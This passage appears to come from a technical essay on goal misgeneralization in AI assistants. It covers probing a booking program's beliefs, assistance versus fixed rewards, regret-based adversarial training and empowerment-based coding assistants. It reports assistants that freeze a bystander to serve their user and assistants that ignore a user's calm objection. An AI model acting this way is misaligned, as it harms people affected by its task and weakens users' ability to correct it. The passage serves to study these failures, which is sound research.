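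The experimenter would fit one probe for the probability of each city and another for tone, using histories in which the two vary independently. They would then compare both probes with probes fitted to the untrained network. If no combination of layers let a probe read the belief, the network might not represent it, just as the CoinRun agent seemed to have no representation of the coin.

If the belief were readable, she could start from a hesitant message that leaves the two San Josés equally likely. Both kinds of program ask a question here, but they should respond differently to changes in their activations:

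| Change to the activations | Uncertainty-driven program | Cue-driven program |
|---|---|---|
| Belief set to 99% Costa Rica | Books Costa Rica | Still asks |
| Belief set to 99% California | Books California | Still asks |
| Tone set to firm, belief held at 50% | Still asks | Books one of them |

Changing the belief also distinguishes it from a simple signal for ambiguity. A belief about the goal should control both whether the program asks the question and which ticket it books. Switching off an ambiguity signal could stop the question, but it would not determine which ticket the program books.

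A further test would vary the penalty for asking a question during training and show the program its current value. With the belief set to 90%, the program should ask when the penalty is 0.1, which puts the threshold for booking at 95%, and book when the penalty is 0.4, which puts it at 80%. A program that passed this test in situations unlike those in training would be weighing its uncertainty against the penalty, as the ideal assistant does.

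If changing the belief had no effect, the experimenter would still have to check that she had found the right direction. Distributed Alignment Search, the reference method in *Pretty Linear Liars*, finds directions by trying interventions and keeping those that change the output as intended. This search could also find a direction that forces the program to book without changing its belief, so she would need to test the direction on new messages and new cities.

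She would also need to train many networks from different random starting points, some without any distinguishing cases and others with 1% or 10%. Comparing them would show how often the reward has to separate tone from ambiguity before the belief begins to control the program's questions.

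## Assistance rewards compared with fixed rewards

A fixed reward function rewards the same outcome in every episode, such as reaching the coin in CoinRun. With an assistance reward, the rewarded outcome changes between episodes, and the assistant cannot see what it is. No published experiment appears to have trained agents on both kinds of reward in the same environment and compared how often their goals misgeneralize, so any comparison has to rely on arguments and indirect evidence.

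A good experiment would need three groups of agents, because an assistance game both varies the goal and hides it. The first group would train on a single goal, the second would see a goal that varies, and the third would have to infer a varying goal from a partner. If the second group generalized as well as the third, variety alone would explain the benefit of assistance rewards.

### What a changing goal rules out

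When the goal keeps changing, a network cannot score well by storing one goal in its weights. With ten equally likely destinations, a program that always books the same one earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per booking. Training on this reward therefore eliminates every proxy that ignores the human, whereas the CoinRun agent lost no reward in training by running to the wall.

Training on varied objects does not by itself teach an agent to find out what someone wants. Brown and Young found that agents trained on objects with more distinct colors and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object. These agents did not learn to check which object was the goal. They had no partner to learn from, and their training mazes never contained two objects that might each be the goal.

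People can also correct an assistant by objecting. The CoinRun agent had no input through which a person could tell it about the coin, so only retraining could change its goal. But this advantage depends on the assistant having learned to treat objections as evidence, and it may have learned a simpler rule for responding to them.

### What every training goal has in common

An assistance game also gives the designer more to get wrong than a fixed reward does, because she has to choose the range of goals, a model of the human, and the ways the human can correct the assistant. For example, if simulated users always object to a mistake at once, the assistant may learn that silence means approval, when a real user might be silent because she has stepped away.

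The range of training goals matters most for features that all those goals share. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant only on houses and tested it on houses it had not seen. Suppose every training house has a roof, and a user then wants an open courtyard. The assistant might infer the material and height of her walls correctly but still add a roof. Testing on unseen houses would not reveal the problem, because they have roofs too.

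Training on more goals does not necessarily help. Adding ten independent features with two options each, such as the material of the walls, would multiply the number of possible houses by about a thousand. But if every house in training has a roof, the assistant still learns nothing about users who don't want one, because its reward for the roof is as fixed as the reward in CoinRun.

Even an ideal assistant that updates by Bayes' rule cannot learn a goal that starts with a probability of zero, whatever the user does. Suppose that 1% of training goals have no roof, and that users who want no roof break a new roof block 90% of the time, while other users do so 2% of the time. Each broken block then multiplies the odds that the user wants no roof by 45, which raises the probability from 1% to 31% after one broken block and 95% after two. If every training goal has a roof, the ideal assistant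 treats every broken block as an accident and keeps repairing the roof.

An assistance reward should therefore make misgeneralization less likely for features of the goal that vary in training, provided the human's behavior reveals them. It does not help with features that stay constant, and it introduces a new risk that the agent will learn the wrong way to infer the goal from the human's behavior.

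### Training where the agent falls furthest short

With either kind of reward, a developer can reduce the risk by training on more distinguishing cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to find these cases automatically, using the mazes with cheese described earlier, which they call *levels*. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, such as when the cheese is in the corner that the proxy favors. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores below the optimum on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

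Consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and falls short by more than C in every distinguishing level. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so

average loss in training ≤ α, and average loss in deployment > βC.

For α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. Training that maximizes the average reward can produce such a policy.

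The alternative is to minimize the worst-case *regret*. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best achievable reward there and the reward it gets:

G(π; level) = max_π′ V(π′; level) − V(π; level),

where V is the expected reward. A second program, the *adversary*, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent pursues the proxy, the adversary can choose only distinguishing levels, where its regret exceeds C. The share α no longer matters.

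In these mazes the agent sees the whole level, so some policy has zero regret in every level. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. Its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of those levels, including the one in deployment. The paper also proves the converse: any policy with this guarantee for all mixtures must have nearly minimal worst-case regret.

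Minimizing regret is different from maximizing the worst-case reward. An adversary that looks for low rewards can choose mazes where walls enclose the cheese and every policy earns nothing. These mazes cause no regret, because no policy could do better. When the researchers used such an adversary in the corner game, about 80% of its levels were unsolvable for most values of α, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

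### What the experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One, PLR⊥, samples levels from the training distribution, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it keeps, such as adding a wall. The researchers calculated regret either exactly, using a separate algorithm to find the best possible reward in each maze, or roughly, using the best reward the agent had ever earned there.

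In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method worked with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. In the dish game, most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than ordinary training did after 1.5 billion.

In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse with the rough estimate than ordinary training did, because the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests. The best recorded reward was therefore too low, so the estimate missed much of the agent's regret. Even some of the more successful agents failed to collect the cheese in some places in the maze.

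When training contained no distinguishing levels at all, the methods worked only if ACCEL's changes could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

The prominence of the proxy also mattered. The agent's input in the dish game marked the dish in six layers of the image and the cheese in only one. When the researchers marked the dish in only one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Hesitation may be similarly prominent to an assistant, since a user can express it in many words while omitting a single detail.

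### Distinguishing levels for an assistant

For the booking program, a level would include the user's destination, her message and any other evidence, such as her calendar. The distinguishing levels for the tone rule are those in which the tone misleads. Unlike the mouse, the program cannot see the whole level, because the destination is hidden.

The guarantee is weaker if the adversary chooses the destination, because regret then compares the program with one that is given the user's destination. If a user gives only "San José", asking which one they mean has a regret of 0.1, because the other program books correctly without asking. No program can guarantee a smaller worst-case regret, so minimizing worst-case regret doesn't require reducing regret below 0.1 in other cases. A program that asks every user a question has a regret of exactly 0.1 in every case, so it counts as optimal.

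Partial evidence also loses its value when the program minimizes the worst case. A calendar might make it 99% likely that the user wants Costa Rica, but the adversary can always choose the user who wants California. The program would therefore ask, although the ideal assistant would book without asking.

One way to avoid both problems is to let the adversary choose only whether the message is firm or hesitant and clear or ambiguous, while chance still determines the destination. Each rule should then be compared with the best program that is also without access to the destination. The table gives each rule's largest regret at the prices used earlier, assuming that a program books California when the message says only "San José" and the program doesn't ask which one.

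| Rule | Adversary chooses the destination | Adversary chooses only the kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if the leading goal is below 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask if the user sounds hesitant | 2 | 0.9 |
| Always ask | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never ask | 2 | 0.9 |

Only the second design favors the belief rule over always asking. It also restores the stronger guarantee in this small game, because the program can determine from the message which kind it has received.

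The method roughly doubled the computing time in the mazes, from 40 to 80 minutes per run in the two simpler games and from 60 to 110 in the third. An assistant would need extra simulated conversations to estimate its regret, which could take a lot of computation if a large language model plays the user.

Estimating the best possible reward would also be harder. The rough estimate is the best past result, but a program that guesses between two cities will sometimes earn 1 by luck, while the best possible average for an ambiguous message is 0.9. The estimate would therefore be too high, and a program that correctly asks which city was meant would be assigned regret.

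Finally, someone has to supply the unusual cases and a reliable reward for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that such a reward is available. A developer could use a program to delete the country from a message or make its tone firmer, much as ACCEL moves the cheese. These edits could produce distinguishing cases that the original data lacked, though some edited messages might be ones that no real user would write. They would not help with features that nobody thinks to vary. For example, a developer who has only considered houses is unlikely to remove the roof.

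### What each failure would do

The kinds of reward also differ in the harm that misgeneralization causes. Suppose that a program with a fixed reward has learned to send everyone who names San José to California. Here is how its failure compares with three that an assistant might have:

| Failure | Result | Can the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed-reward program pursues the wrong goal | Everyone going to Costa Rica gets the wrong ticket | Only by rejecting the booking or stopping the program |
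| An assistant stops asking | Some confident users get the wrong ticket | Yes, if it still responds to objections and she notices in time |
| An assistant asks pointlessly | Users lose time and may stop reading the questions | Yes, by answering, unless it keeps asking |
| An assistant defers to the wrong signal | It changes a correct booking because a companion complains loudly | Perhaps not, since it may ignore her calm objection |

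The fixed-reward program may do the most damage here, but its error is also the easiest to find, because a single test with a traveler to Costa Rica exposes it. The assistant, by contrast, may work well for most users and fail only for those with an unusual manner. An agent with a fixed reward also largely avoids the risk of deferring to the wrong signal, because it takes no instructions.

### Helping without inferring a goal

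A different approach is to reward an assistant for increasing the human's *empowerment*, which is her ability to bring about changes. One common measure is the mutual information between her action A and a later state S⁺, given the current state s:

I(A; S⁺ | s).

A person who chooses evenly among four moves, each leading to a different square, has 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block two of the moves, and trying either leaves her where she is, she has 1.5 bits. An assistant can raise this number by moving a box, without knowing where she wants to go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made the measure practical for larger environments by training networks to estimate how much the human's action changes the likelihood of each future state.

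*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, since almost anyone would write the same thing. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

Their method, Empower, takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then computes the probability of the text that follows, one word or symbol at a time. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation for which

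−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η,

where η is a chosen threshold. If the next four symbols have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.25. With η = 0.32, the product must stay above 0.8, so the assistant learns to write three symbols and stop. The training programs were 4,138 solutions written by another language model, and nobody had to rate the suggestions.

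Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant with 18 people. Each person worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with a comparison assistant, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

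| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People also found Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's advantage was that it interrupted less and its suggestions needed less correction. The study does not show whether people solved more problems with Empower. In simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved more problems with Empower than with assistants trained to write suggestions of a fixed or random length.

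This approach avoids some of the failures of an assistance reward. The designer does not have to list possible goals. The assistant also avoids pointless questions, because it asks none and instead stops at a choice and lets the person make it.

Other failures remain. A building assistant whose predictor had learned from houses would still add a roof, because roofs are predictable. A booking program would complete "San José" with "California" if nearly all users did, and the few travelers going to Costa Rica would have to catch the mistake. The trained model may also rely on surface cues, such as the end of a line, to decide when to stop, because it was trained to imitate selected text rather than rewarded directly for empowerment. Ellis and colleagues tested it only on competitive programming problems, where such cues may work unusually well.

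Empowerment is also a proxy by design, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that it stands in for the human's reward. A choice can be unpredictable without being important. For example, a variable's name affects many later lines of code, but the programmer may not care what it is. A traveler who wants the cheapest ticket gains little from an assistant that keeps every option open. In such cases an assistant could pursue empowerment perfectly and still be unhelpful, which would be a fault in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

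*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares this objective with one based on inferring the user's goal. The researchers trained assistants on each objective in small grid worlds, where the assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander pursued her own goal. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

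| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objectives differed significantly only for the two more powerful assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because her movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant's reward assumed that the bystander would move at random, which gave it less reason to stop her. But the comparison somewhat favors the empowerment objective, because Yang and colleagues measured harm as a loss of empowerment.

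Neither reward gave any weight to the bystander, so these harms are not evidence that the assistants learned the wrong goal. In a preliminary test, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced it, but the user reached fewer of her goals.
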